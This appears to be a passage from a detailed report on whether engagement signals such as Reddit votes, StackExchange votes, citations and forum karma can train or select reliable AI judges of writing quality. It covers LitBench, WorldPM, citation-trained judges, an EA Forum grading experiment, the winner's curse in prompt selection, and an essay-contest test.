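| 395,000 | 10-vote minimum and vote gap | About 65% |
| 1.03 million | Timing rule and vote gap | About 70% |
| 43,827 | All of them | Above 70% |

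The largest set had more than twenty times as many pairs as LitBench but produced a worse judge, which in most cases strongly preferred the longer story. The extra pairs could average out random errors but not the bias towards length.

The comparison doesn't show how much each filter adds, because the first two versions differ in more than one way. The million pairs used the timing rule instead of the 10-vote minimum applied to the 395,000 pairs, and neither set was balanced for length. The five-point difference between them could understate the value of the timing rule, because the million pairs also included stories with hardly any votes.

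The test set also gives the full recipe an advantage, because Fein and colleagues built it with the same filters. A judge that prefers long stories will do badly on pairs balanced for length. A judge trained without the timing rule may learn to prefer whatever is common in early posts, perhaps quick jokes, and so do badly on a test set in which the later story always won. The experiment shows that the filters help a judge predict filtered votes. To show that they also help it recognise better writing, the researchers would need labels that don't come from votes.

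Errors, like length, can give a judge a superficial clue to which text people preferred. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) collected pairs of creative texts with human preference labels and removed differences in length, grammatical errors and factual mistakes. Existing scalar reward models averaged 52.7% accuracy on these pairs, barely better than guessing. LitBench does not control for errors, so its judges could score higher by spotting them. The gain is probably small, since the researchers who read 50 pairs found grammatical errors in only a few of the losing stories.

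Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *StoryAlign*, used a different engagement signal for fiction, the number of readers. They took stories from Douban, a Chinese website, and grouped those that shared a genre or came from the same author's column. Within a group, they labelled the story with more readers as the winner and had a language model write a prompt that would fit both. Comparing stories from one author's column is a good way to remove the effect of fame, which LitBench leaves in. Readership is a poor label in other respects, though. It is the n in v = n × s, which the timing rule is meant to cancel out, and people decide whether to open a story before they know if it is good.

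Their judge picked the best of four stories in 75.0% of cases on the team's own benchmark, compared with 66.3% for the best existing model and 25% for guessing. This result provides little evidence for or against readership as a label, because only about 6,000 of the roughly 100,000 training pairs came from Douban's readership figures. Most of the others paired a human story with a deliberately damaged version of it, or used a language model's choice between two stories. The benchmark's labels also came mainly from language models, though people checked the results and settled cases where the models strongly disagreed.

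### A test with new readers

Fein and colleagues collected some labels independent of Reddit's votes. They had two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, write 64 stories for each of 40 LitBench prompts. Their scalar judge ranked the stories, and 46 paid readers in the United States and Britain compared the top-ranked story with the bottom-ranked one. Between 10 and 13 people read each pair.

According to the preprint, the readers chose the story the judge preferred 57% of the time and the other story 41%. The peer-reviewed version gives 56.4% and 43.6%. The readers saw no vote counts and didn't know the writers' reputations, so herding and fame can't explain the result. The judge had evidently learned something about stories that people outside Reddit also like, and could apply it to machine-written text despite having trained on human writing.

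The effect is small, however, even though the judge was comparing its first choice out of 64 with its last, which should be about the easiest comparison it could make. If each prompt supplied one pair, the study had between 400 and 520 judgments, which gives a margin of error of four to five points. The true margin is wider, because people who read the same pair react partly to the same peculiarities. The preference could therefore be anywhere from very slight to moderate.

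The 78% and 56.4% figures aren't directly comparable, so the fall between them doesn't show that the judge lost most of its ability on new stories. The 78% measures its agreement with the combined votes of a crowd, while the 56.4% measures its agreement with one reader at a time, and individual readers disagree a lot. If every reader independently had a 56.4% chance of choosing the judge's favourite, the majority of a group of 11 would choose it about 67% of the time. Stories by the same two models are also likely to resemble one another more than stories by different people do, which could make them harder to judge.

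According to the preprint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on the new stories. The comparison somewhat favored the trained judge, which had selected the pairs, so they were the ones on which its preferences were strongest. A fairer test would also have included the stories that Claude ranked first and last.

In the peer-reviewed version, Fein and colleagues report less encouraging results from running their best judge on five sets of writing comparisons from another research group, which mostly involve edited drafts of machine-written text. Its accuracy was 66.8% on one set and between 47% and 54% on the other four. Two versions of the same draft may differ by only a few phrases, which makes the task hard for a judge trained on whole stories. Still, near-chance accuracy on four sets suggests that the judge had not learned a general sense of good prose.

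### Later judges on LitBench

More recent judges have not matched the original 78%. *EnGRICH* reports LitBench scores of 57.4% to 69.8% for six openly available reward models, along with scores for several judges trained for the paper. The table shows some of these scores next to the results of Fein and colleagues.

| Judge | Use of LitBench's training pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fein and colleagues' scalar judge (8 billion parameters) | All of them | 78% |
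| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, zero-shot | Only to choose the prompt | 73% |
| *EnGRICH*, built on Gemma 3 (12 billion) | Part of a general mixture | 69.6% |
| Gemma 3 (12 billion) before this training | None | 67.0% |
| *EnGRICH*, built on Qwen3 (4 billion) | Part of a general mixture | 65.7% |
| Qwen3 (4 billion) before this training | None | 62.8% |

The *EnGRICH* judges were trained on 60,000 pairs that covered programming, mathematics, safety and general assistance as well as stories, and the training raised their LitBench scores by less than three points. When the same team used the same pairs but rewarded only the correct verdict, the Gemma judge's score fell slightly, to 66.7%. Size can't fully explain the gap between Gemma and the judge that reached 78%, since Gemma is larger. The other judge's greater focus on stories in training probably matters more, but the training methods also differed.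 Fein and colleagues adjusted all of their model's weights, while the *EnGRICH* team trained small add-on layers and left the original weights unchanged.

A model that does well on other tasks also won't necessarily predict votes on stories well. Among the six open reward models, UltraRM-13B had the lowest average over seven benchmarks but the highest score on LitBench. UniRRM-14B had the highest average but came third on LitBench, with 63.1%.

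No LitBench score seems to have been published for any of the leading commercial models of 2026, so it isn't known whether training on votes still beats a good zero-shot judge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from early 2025, and a current model might well close a five-point gap. But a high score would now be harder to interpret, because the test stories have been publicly online since 2023 or soon after, and a newer model may have been trained on some of them, possibly with their vote counts.

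## Does a judge trained on one crowd work elsewhere?

Fein and colleagues trained a story judge on Reddit votes, and it had only modest success with new readers and machine-written stories. But those votes all came from a single forum, whose users have their own tastes. Other researchers have trained judges on votes from many forums, or on citations, and tested them on quite different tasks.

### Votes as preparation for better labels

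In 2021 Anthropic wanted judges that could tell which of two answers was more helpful or honest, but labels made for that purpose were expensive. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* describes a way to use fewer of them. A model first learned to predict ordinary text. It then learned to score pairs from large public sources, which were votes on StackExchange and Reddit and Wikipedia edits that other people had quickly reverted as vandalism. The company's researchers called this stage preference model pre-training. Finally, the model trained on a small set of labels for the task itself.

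The researchers tried this on models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The seven datasets for the last stage covered people's choices between summaries, likely continuations of a passage and several kinds of moral judgment. With 500 or 5,000 labelled pairs, large models did better on average if they had trained on the public data first.

A vote on a programming answer carries no information about whether it is wrong to break a promise, so the benefit of training on votes was probably more general. After training on many comparisons, a model has internal features that help it separate well-received text from badly received text. A few hundred labels may then be enough to teach it which of those features matter for a new task. Developers can also use these labels to correct the crowd's biases, for example by favouring a short answer where forum voters would have favoured a long one.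 But all these judges trained on labels for the task before the test, so we can't tell from the results how well votes work alone.

### Fifteen million pairs from StackExchange

*WorldPM*, by researchers at Alibaba and Fudan University, examined the harder case, where a judge trained only on votes is tested on tasks from elsewhere. The team trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on 800,000 pairs each from StackExchange, Reddit and Quora (another question-and-answer site), and on a set from StackExchange's mathematics board alone. The table gives each judge's accuracy. The first column of results uses votes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors choose between two chatbots' answers.

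| Source of training votes | Visitors' choices between chatbots | Right answers against wrong ones | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 60.2% | 57.7% | 69.0% |
| Reddit | 55.1% | 59.4% | 77.0% |
| StackExchange, all subjects | 62.8% | 62.1% | 84.4% |
| StackExchange, mathematics only | 62.9% | 62.0% | 83.3% |

The researchers suspect that StackExchange did best because its strict moderation removes replies with little substance. To look for errors in the votes, they scored the pairs with an existing reward model and discarded the pairs it ranked differently from the voters. This filtering improved the Quora judge on every benchmark but clearly helped the StackExchange judge on only one, which suggests that StackExchange's votes had fewer errors.

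Other features of StackExchange may have helped too. Readers can often test an answer, which is easier with code than with marriage advice. The asker can also mark an answer as accepted, which the team counted as an extra vote. Reddit may be a better source than the table suggests, because *WorldPM* describes no correction for posting time.

The mathematics row is the most surprising, because a judge trained only on votes about mathematics predicted choices between chatbots as well as one trained on every subject. It presumably learned to prefer clearly explained answers that address the question, which people value in most subjects. Still, 62.9% is not high, even allowing for disagreement among the visitors.

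The team then collected about 15 million StackExchange pairs and used them to train models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. During training, they measured the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs from other sources, and the results depended heavily on the type of test.

All three models steadily improved at rejecting answers that read well but contain a factual error, drift off the question or leave something out. Only the largest, with 72 billion parameters, improved on all six tests of recognising correct answers, which covered programming, mathematics, knowledge and following instructions. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, and the smallest improved on none. A small model may be unable to tell which proof is correct, even if votes can teach it to prefer correct proofs.

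On subjective preferences, more votes did not help at any size. Whether the choices came from Chatbot Arena visitors, trained annotators or GPT-4, the loss soon levelled off or began to rise.

*WorldPM* attributes much of this to style. Early in training, a judge picked the voters' favourite in 82% of pairs where the favourite was longer, but in only 57% where it was shorter. The first figure then stayed about the same while the second kept rising, so the judge came to rely less on length. This is an improvement, but it can lower the judge's agreement with people who like long answers. After adjustment for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model generally did better than the 7-billion one.

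Style can't be the whole explanation, however. After the adjustment, more training data still brought no improvement, and the results for the trained annotators hardly changed. Part of the problem may be that StackExchange voters and the people who compare chatbots want different things.

The votes were again useful as preparation for training on other labels. The researchers trained 72-billion-parameter judges on purpose-made comparisons, with and without first training them on the StackExchange votes, and adjusted the scores for style.

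| Purpose-made pairs | Test | Without StackExchange votes | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 7,000 | Mathematics | 69.9% | 77.2% |
| About 7,000 | Visitors' choices between chatbots | 64.8% | 66.7% |
| About 800,000 | Mathematics | 79.4% | 83.0% |
| About 800,000 | Visitors' choices between chatbots | 68.1% | 68.9% |

The votes helped less when good labels were plentiful, and less on preferences than on mathematics. They also couldn't replace good labels. On both tests, the judge trained on 800,000 purpose-made pairs and no votes beat the one trained on 7,000 pairs and millions of votes.

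### Citations as the crowd's verdict

Tong and colleagues compared papers by citations, which usually come from people who know the field. They drew their training pairs from 2.1 million papers released up to 2024. Both papers in a pair came from the same narrow subject category and roughly the same time, because older papers have had longer to collect citations and some fields cite more than others. The more-cited paper had to lead by at least 8 citations and by at least 30% of its own total. A pair with 20 and 12 citations qualified, but one with 100 and 75 did not. The main test required a lead of at least 32 citations and 50% of the more-cited paper's total, so its pairs should be easier than many in training.

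The researchers counted a pair as correct only if the judge chose the right paper in both orders. Under this rule, random guessing would score 25% and always choosing the first paper would score 0%. This makes a high score more impressive but improvements harder to interpret. One small model went from 5.3% to 61.9%, and much of that gain must have come from learning to ignore the order of the papers.

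The best judge, built on a 30-billion-parameter model, scored 82.7% on the main test, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% with no training on the task. With 1,000 test pairs, that difference is well within the margin of error, and OpenAI has since released stronger models. The better argument for the trained judge is that a fairly small model can match a much larger one.

The next table shows how the same 30-billion-parameter model did on other tests. For the two rows marked with an asterisk, the team trained a separate version only on computer science papers.

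| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations of papers from 2025 (904 pairs) | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Peer-review scores (611 pairs) | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention (599 pairs) | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Citations in physics* | 64.4% | 70.9% |
| Citations in mathematics* | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Citations in biology (160 pairs) | 65.0% | 70.6% |

On 194 pairs from September to December 2025, after the underlying model's release, accuracy still rose from 69.6% to 81.4%, so the judge's success with later papers doesn't come from having read about them. But Tong and colleagues counted these citations in July 2026, when the papers were less than a year old. Early citations favour fashionable topics, and the researchers acknowledge that some papers attract little notice at first and become influential later.

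Transfer between fields was weaker. In physics, the version trained only on computer science reached 70.9%, while the judge trained on every field reached 81.2%. Part of this gap may be due to less training data, since computer science supplied only about a tenth of the pairs. The gain in biology was nine pairs out of 160 and could be chance. Those pairs should also have been easy, because the median difference within a pair was 134 citations.

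The peer-review result comes from easy comparisons. From submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, the team kept only papers with scores in the top or bottom tenth for their year. They also left out papers on which the reviewers were unsure or disagreed. The papers in a typical pair were 6.1 points apart on a ten-point scale, so the test shows that the judge can tell acclaimed papers from very poor ones. Most real decisions are between papers that are much closer in score.

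### Do citations measure merit or visibility?

The peer-review scores are still some evidence of merit, because reviewers usually score a submission before it has many citations and so can't simply follow the count. A judge that had learned only which topics were popular might not have agreed with the reviewers so often.

The result for online attention suggests the opposite. The scores come from Altmetric, which tracks mentions of research in places like news reports and social media, so they measure attention rather than quality. The judge improved almost as much on these scores as on peer review. But good papers also tend to attract attention, so this result is compatible with either explanation.

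Tong and colleagues tested whether their judge had merely learned to recognise well-known laboratories or popular subjects. In 541 test pairs, both papers involved the same computer scientist and came from the same subject category and quarter of the year. In another 245 pairs, the papers were on closely related topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 points on these sets, so the judge had learned more than that.

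These controls leave out many influences on citations. One of a researcher's papers may have a famous co-author or a press release that another lacks. A paper may also be cited because it provides a convenient dataset or contains a mistake that many people want to correct. The judge gets only titles, abstracts and dates, so it can't check whether a result is sound.

One published example shows how hard it is to separate a paper's merit from the size of its audience. The judge's only task was to pick which of two papers had more citations, and it correctly chose one on Group Sequence Policy Optimization, a training method, over one on generating training data. Its written reasons included the lasting usefulness of such methods and the papers' "citation momentum". The method came from Alibaba's Qwen team, whose models many researchers use, so the paper's citations could reflect a good idea,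 a large audience or both. The judge is best understood as predicting how a research community will receive a paper, which depends partly on merit.

### Rewarding a model for its research ideas

Tong and colleagues also used a citation-trained judge to train a model that proposes research. The model received the title and abstract of a recent paper and wrote eight ideas for follow-up work, each as a new title and abstract. A 4-billion-parameter version of the judge compared each idea with the other seven. An idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won, and training made the model more likely to write ideas like the winners.

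The researchers then compared the trained model's ideas with those of the original model on 200 papers. Three language models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) voted on each pair. The trained 30-billion-parameter model won 81.5% of the time on these papers and 83.0% on another 200 that appeared after its training period.

Much of this gain did not depend on citations. When the team repeated the training with a judge that had never learned from citations, the model still won 73.0% and 70.5% of its comparisons. Learning from citations therefore added 8.5 and 12.5 points, and training the model to score well with a judge accounted for the rest of its lead over the 50% expected by chance.

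The three voting models in the test also had to pick which idea would get more citations, the same criterion the judge applied during training. Their majority vote was right 84.4% of the time on real papers, but it may be less accurate on invented ones, because an abstract can promise a result that nobody has obtained. Tong and colleagues note that nobody carried out the proposed experiments. So far, the evidence shows only that the model learned to write ideas that other language models predict will be highly cited.

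### Whose preferences does a vote record?

The mathematics result from StackExchange suggests that the subject matters little. It is weaker evidence about differences in values, since the boards share a site and much of its culture. *COMPO* (Kumar, Park and colleagues, 2024) looked at communities that discuss similar things but reward different answers. For example, the Reddit history forum r/AskHistorians expects detailed answers with sources, while r/History has no such rule.

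The ComPRed dataset has about 1.4 million training pairs from 187 Reddit forums on science, finance, history, politics, and gender and sexuality. It uses the timing rule and requires the winner to have at least twice as many votes as the loser. Its creators trained one set of scalar judges on the text alone and another on the text and the forum's name.

Telling judges the forum's name raised their accuracy by only 0.1 points on science, 0.8 on politics and 1.2 on gender and sexuality, and every judge scored between 63% and 67%. One explanation is that most of what a judge can learn from votes is common to all these communities. Another is that the question often reveals the forum, so the name adds nothing. Kumar and colleagues found some support for the second explanation when they trained models to write answers. The forum's name helped slightly less when another model could easily guess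 the forum from the question.

The forum's name made more difference to those written answers. GPT-4 compared answers from a model that received the name with answers from one that didn't, and predicted which would get more upvotes in that forum. The model with the name won from 55% of comparisons (on gender and sexuality) to 62% (on history). When the researchers instead gave it the name of a random forum on the same theme, its answers usually lost to those written with the right name, by the widest margin on politics.

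People who tried to predict the votes gave a similar overall result, favouring the answers written with the forum's name 46.5% of the time and the others 37.1%, with the rest ties. The gap was widest for r/Conservative, at 50.6% to 27.6%. When someone there asked for reliable news sources, the answer written without the name listed CNN and *The New York Times*, while the one written with it listed *National Review* and Fox News. The human results were mixed on history, where GPT-4's judgments had shown the largest advantage. The annotators agreed only moderately, and many were not regular members of the forums.

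A vote shows what a forum's users want to see there. If a developer pools votes from several forums without telling the judge which forum each came from, the judge learns mainly from the biggest ones. In the politics part of ComPRed, r/PoliticalDiscussion supplies almost eleven times as many training pairs as r/Conservative. Giving the judge the forum's name can limit this problem, but Kumar and colleagues warn that models fitted to one community may repeat its stereotypes and strengthen echo chambers.

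The name also can't show disagreement within a forum. An answer with 60 upvotes and 40 downvotes has the same net score as one with 20 upvotes and no downvotes, although only the first divided its voters.

### Which signals and tasks have transferred?

Votes on practical questions have transferred best, and mainly to tests in which one answer is clearly wrong or incomplete. This is useful, but developers often have other ways to check such answers. *WorldPM* notes that fixed rules now supply accurate rewards for much of mathematics and programming, and that learned judges remain indispensable mainly on subjective tasks. Extra StackExchange votes brought no improvement on those tasks.

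Judges trained on citations have worked well on newer papers and for predicting other measures of how researchers receive a paper, but less well on papers from other fields. Taste in fiction and the preferences of political communities seem to depend more on the audience. A company can avoid a change of audience by training a judge on its own users' reactions, as Meta did with heart reactions, but it still has to check whether those reactions measure what it wants.

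For a new audience or purpose, the evidence favours using votes first and purpose-made labels afterwards. In Anthropic's experiments, this order helped even with only 500 labels, which one person could produce in about 17 hours at two minutes each.

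## Can engagement pick the better judge or the better prompt?

Developers can use votes to choose a judge instead of training one on them, and choosing takes far fewer texts than training. But choosing by votes only works if the judge that agrees best with the votes is also the best judge of quality.

### The EA Forum experiment

Alejandro Botas argued for this in the 2025 write-up with Brooks, after using language models to grade posts on the EA Forum. He wanted a cheap measure of "epistemic quality", roughly how well reasoned and informative a post is. Such a measure could help people find good posts that few had noticed, or give writers a first review before they publish.

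Botas took every fourth post since the start of 2024. A language model scored each post from 1 to 10 against a rubric, using relevant context from earlier posts that was also selected by a language model. Five of the rubrics covered the value of the post's information, how well it explains itself, the soundness of its reasoning, the strength of its evidence, and whether its level of detail suits the reader. A sixth combined these into an overall score. Botas left out accuracy because he found it hard to write a workable rubric for it, so a well-argued post built on false claims could still score well.

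In one comparison, he gave models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series a one-line prompt asking them to consider a post's "holistic epistemic quality" and rate it from 1 to 10. The more capable models' scores correlated more strongly with karma. In the other, he used only GPT-5 mini, and its scores correlated more strongly with karma when he gave it the detailed rubrics and context instead of the one-line prompt. Either the rubrics or the context could explain that improvement, because he changed both together. He shows the correlations only in charts.

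The models might have memorized the karma scores from their training data. Botas thinks this is unlikely because the correlations were about the same for posts written before and after the models' knowledge cutoff, the date their training data ends.

### Tuning graders "up to some point"

Botas reasons that karma partly reflects quality, so a better measure of quality should usually correlate more strongly with it. This should hold "up to some point", where noise and the limits of voters' judgment stop the correlation from rising. He believes graders haven't reached that point, because better models and prompts still raise the correlation. Replying to a reader, he added that models' quality scores are probably still worse than karma, so karma could guide the choice of prompts, context and even models. He was tentative about this and asked readers whether they agreed.

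Karma ranked the GPT-5 models in the expected order, which gives him some support, because there are other reasons to think that the stronger models are better at assessing arguments. But a measure that separates strong models from weak ones may still be too crude to choose between two prompts for the same model.

One commenter doubted that chatbots judge reasoning well and worried that the scores measured tone or complex language, which would also correlate with karma. Another pointed out that the grader gave a news update and jobs listing a particularly high score for epistemic quality. A jobs listing contains few arguments, so the score presumably reflected something else, such as tidy presentation, although this is only one example.

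Botas accepted that the scores partly measure things that models confuse with quality, but noted that the scores also depend on what the model is asked. Scores for quality and for controversy both correlated with karma and with the number of comments, but quality correlated more with karma and controversy more with comments. If the grader's scores had reflected only a general impression of each post, both sets would have shown the same pattern.

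This shows that the prompts separate quality from controversy. It doesn't answer the objection about tone, because polished posts may well win votes without starting arguments, so a grader that mistook polish for good reasoning could produce the same result. The first commenter suggested a more useful test, which was to ask the model how articulate or well structured each post is. If those scores predicted karma as well as the reasoning scores do, the correlation with karma would be poor evidence that the grader recognises sound reasoning.

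Botas also had the model estimate each author's fame, and found that fame correlated slightly more with the quality scores than with measures such as how clickable the title was. He calls this "perhaps reassuring" for the community. Good writers may have become well known, and the grader may also have given higher scores to the style or favourite subjects of established members. If so, fame would be a confound that affects both karma and the judge's scores.

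Rob Gordon, who contributed to the same write-up, has already used the results to build a template for a writing assistant called Winnow, in which five AI reviewers comment on a draft. He based the reviewers on criteria that correlated with karma, such as use of evidence and overall reasoning quality. Gordon wants the tool both to show writers how readers might receive a post and to encourage stronger arguments, but these aims conflict when voters prefer something other than a strong argument.

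### When the better judge has the lower correlation

A numerical example shows how choosing by karma can go wrong. Take the earlier model of karma, with a weight of 0.4 on quality and 0.5 on confounds:

K = 0.4Q + 0.5X + noise

The scale is the same as before, and Q and X are again independent. A judge's score can be written in the same way:

J = qQ + xX + noise

Here q is the judge's correlation with quality and x is its correlation with the confounds. If the two noise terms are unrelated, multiplying the equations and taking the average gives

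correlation of J with K = 0.4q + 0.5x

| Judge | Correlation with quality (q) | Correlation with confounds (x) | Correlation with karma |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Perfect | 1.0 | 0 | 0.40 |

Judge A is much better at recognising quality, but a developer who used karma to pick a judge would choose judge B, even over a perfect judge.

The example also shows that "up to some point" is only partly right. A judge that ignores the confounds can't get above a 0.40 correlation with karma, but tuning on karma would push past that towards the maximum of 0.64, which a judge reaches by weighting quality and confounds in the same proportions as karma does. That judge's correlation with quality is 0.62, so tuning all the way would improve a poor grader with a q of 0.3 but make judge A worse. The correlation with karma would go up in both cases, so the developer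 can't use it to decide when to stop.

For any two judges, the gap in their correlations with karma is 0.4 times the difference in q plus 0.5 times the difference in x. Karma therefore ranks the better judge higher unless the other judge's extra reliance on confounds is more than 0.8 times (0.4/0.5) the better judge's lead on quality. Judge A leads by 0.3 on quality, so karma would rank the two correctly if B's x were less than 0.24. Because B's x is 0.5, karma ranks B higher.

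Ranking by karma is therefore safe when the candidates rely on confounds to the same extent. This is easier to arrange if the confounds aren't visible in the text, or if someone has balanced the data so that they don't help, as Fein and colleagues did with length. It is also safe when one judge is a noisier version of the other, because noise reduces q and x in the same proportion. For example, ranking by karma should correctly place the average of ten runs of a model above a single run. The same may be true of models of different sizes from one series, although a stronger model could also be better at spotting what voters like. The risk is greatest when the judges are given different questions, such as one about quality and another about popularity.

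### How many posts does a comparison need?

Even when karma would rank two judges correctly, a small sample may not. The standard error of a correlation r, which is its typical chance error, is about (1 − r²)/√n for n posts. Suppose one judge's true correlation with karma is 0.30 and another's is 0.35, and each scores a separate sample of n posts. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.91² + 0.88²)/√n ≈ 1.26/√n

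A difference is conventionally considered statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, which would happen only 5% of the time if the judges were equally good. Setting 1.96 × 1.26/√n equal to 0.05 gives an n of about 2,500 posts per judge. With that many posts, the test would still miss a true difference of 0.05 about half the time, because the measured difference is about as likely to fall below 0.05 as above it. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 5,000 posts per judge.

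Scoring the same posts with both judges makes it much easier to tell which is better, because a post that got a few lucky early votes affects both judges' correlations with engagement in much the same way. If the two judges' scores have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, about 540 posts are enough for the difference between their correlations with engagement to reach 1.96 standard errors, compared with about 1,300 if the scores have a correlation of only 0.5.

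More posts don't remove bias, however. Judges A and B have correlations of 0.32 and 0.45 with karma. With about 330 posts per judge, that difference would be statistically significant, but it would still point the developer to the wrong judge.

### The winner's curse

Developers often compare dozens of prompts. Some will happen to suit the posts in the sample, so the highest score usually reflects luck as well as quality. This is called the winner's curse. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that it affects prompt selection even though the model's weights never change. If researchers choose a prompt and report its accuracy on the same labelled data, the figure will tend to be too high.

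*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the size of the effect. On a fresh set of test data, the winner's score overstates its true value by an average of

(1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured scores, and h² is the share of the variance in those scores that comes from real differences between candidates. κ is how far, on average, the highest of K random draws from a bell curve lies above the mean, in standard deviations. It is about 1.9 for 20 candidates and 2.5 for 100.

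The table applies this formula to 20 prompts whose true correlations with karma average 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.03.

| Posts scored | Winner's measured correlation | Winner's true correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| 400 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

With 100 posts, the winning prompt seems to be 0.18 better than the average prompt but is only 0.02 better. The table assumes that chance affects each prompt's score independently. Prompts tested on the same posts share some of the same chance error, which doesn't affect the choice between them, so selection will usually inflate the winner's score less than in the table.

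Rewriting a prompt step by step causes a similar problem. Suppose a developer keeps every edit that raises the measured correlation, and the measurement has a typical chance error of 0.02. About 16% of the time, the developer will keep an edit that actually lowers the correlation by 0.02. When this happens, the error averages 1.53 times its typical size, or about 0.03, according to *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, so the harmful edit looks like an improvement of about 0.01.

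Automated searches can have the same problem. Researchers at RAND tested several ways to make language models grade text and found that a single rubric reduced error most consistently, by 9 to 25 percentage points. Automated prompt optimisation did worse, often adding noise or fitting quirks of the artificial examples used to tune it.

The usual remedy is to choose the judge or prompt on one set of texts and report its result on another, as Fein and colleagues did with their prompts. Testing on new posts from the same forum will show whether a prompt scored well by chance, but not whether it is biased, because the same confounds affect the new posts.

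Choosing by karma can still produce a better judge. Imagine 20 prompts whose q and x vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, and enough posts to measure every correlation exactly. With the weights used above, the prompt that agrees best with karma will on average have a q about 0.12 higher than a typical prompt and an x about 0.15 higher. It relies more on confounds but is also better at recognising quality. Selection lowers q on average only if x tends to fall by more than 0.8 for each unit that q rises across the candidate prompts. That could happen if some of them ask about merit and others ask about popularity.

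### Overall agreement and choices between similar texts

The correlation between a judge's scores and engagement across a whole forum depends both on how well the judge predicts which kinds of post tend to do well and on how well it picks the better of two similar posts. Only the second ability matters for choosing between drafts of the same post, and the overall correlation can be a poor guide to it.

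Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured the gap with 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each prompt had four answers from Llama models, and GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with existing reference scores, which many developers would find acceptable. But when GPT-5 had to pick the best of the four answers, it achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choice would have achieved.

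Much of the overall agreement was about prompts rather than answers. Some prompts got poor answers from every model, and both GPT-5 and the reference scores reflected this. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference scores. Within a single prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. An overall correlation is a weighted sum of the agreement between prompts and the agreement within them:

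r = √(0.74 × 0.81) × r_between + √(0.26 × 0.19) × r_within

With an r_within of 0.27, the second term is only 0.06. A judge unable to distinguish between answers to the same prompt could therefore still have had an overall correlation of about 0.41.

Ties made things worse, as GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave equal scores to two-thirds of the pairs of answers to the same prompt. A scale from 1 to 10, like the one Botas used, probably produces even more ties. On a separate set of 7,000 pairs, asking GPT-5 to compare the two answers directly raised its share of the possible improvement from 21% to 61%. But direct comparison did worse than separate scores in a stricter test with four answers per prompt and a limited computing budget.

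Landesberg also tested five other judges on 500 of the prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within a prompt | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Every judge did worse within prompts than overall. But ranking the five judges by overall correlation gave the same order as ranking them by how well they picked good answers, so a developer who used overall correlation to choose a judge would have chosen well. The developer's main mistake would have been misjudging how good that judge was. Five judges are too few to show that this holds generally, and the reference scores are only a proxy for quality.

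The mix of texts also affects the overall correlation. When Landesberg added one deliberately bad answer for each prompt, GPT-5's correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at comparing the original answers. A sample of forum posts that includes many careless ones would inflate a judge's correlation in the same way.

On the EA Forum, topic has a similar effect to the prompt. A judge that gave high scores to posts about the EA community would agree better with karma, even without comparing any two posts on the same subject. Brooks had sorted the posts by topic into as many as 60 clusters, so the same data could be used to measure how well each judge agrees with karma within a topic. That measure would be more useful for choosing between similar posts, while the overall correlation is more useful for comparing average quality across large groups of posts, provided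 it doesn't come mainly from the popularity of certain topics.

### A test with contest essays

A writing contest offers a cleaner comparison than karma, because readers rate the entries. Scott Alexander runs one on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, where readers submit reviews and other readers score them. In June 2026, Philosophy bear suggested checking whether language models could predict the scores, in *A proposal for an experiment on Scott Alexander's book review contest*, and published the results a few days later in *I've Solved Content Discovery!*

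The test used 57 essays. Two of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku and the larger Claude Opus, each read every essay in ten pairings with different essays, where it was shown first five times and second five times. They scored both essays in a pair from 0 to 10, and an essay's final score was the average of its scores. The two models' combined ranking had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the readers' ranking. Four of the five finalists in the sample were in the models' top five. The fifth, about clinical trials, came 19th, and Philosophy bear suspects that it did better with readers because many of them have a medical background.

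The readers' scores contain noise, because each essay had only about 32 raters and a different group might have scored it differently. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the average score's reliability:

corrected r = r/√R, where R = mρ/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of raters and ρ is the correlation between two raters' scores for the same essays. Philosophy bear assumed a reliability of 0.5, based on studies of similar tasks, and reported a corrected figure of 0.80. If 0.5 means ρ, the formula gives 0.77. It gives 0.80 if 0.5 is instead one rater's correlation with the true average, because ρ is then 0.5², or 0.25. Either way the correction is small, because averaging 32 ratings removes most of the noise.

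The correction raises every judge's correlation in the same proportion, so it can't change which judge ranks first. It also doesn't remove biases that the raters share, such as a preference for essays on medicine.

With 57 essays, the margin of error puts the 0.76 anywhere from roughly 0.6 to 0.85. Philosophy bear decided to average the two models after seeing their separate results, which may have raised the figure a little. The exact order of the finalists and of the lowest-ranked essays was unknown, and part of an early run had to be repeated because a software error had merged or cut off 14 of the texts. The contest results were already public, so the models could have learned them, though Philosophy bear thinks this unlikely. The planned next step is to predict a contest that hasn't finished.

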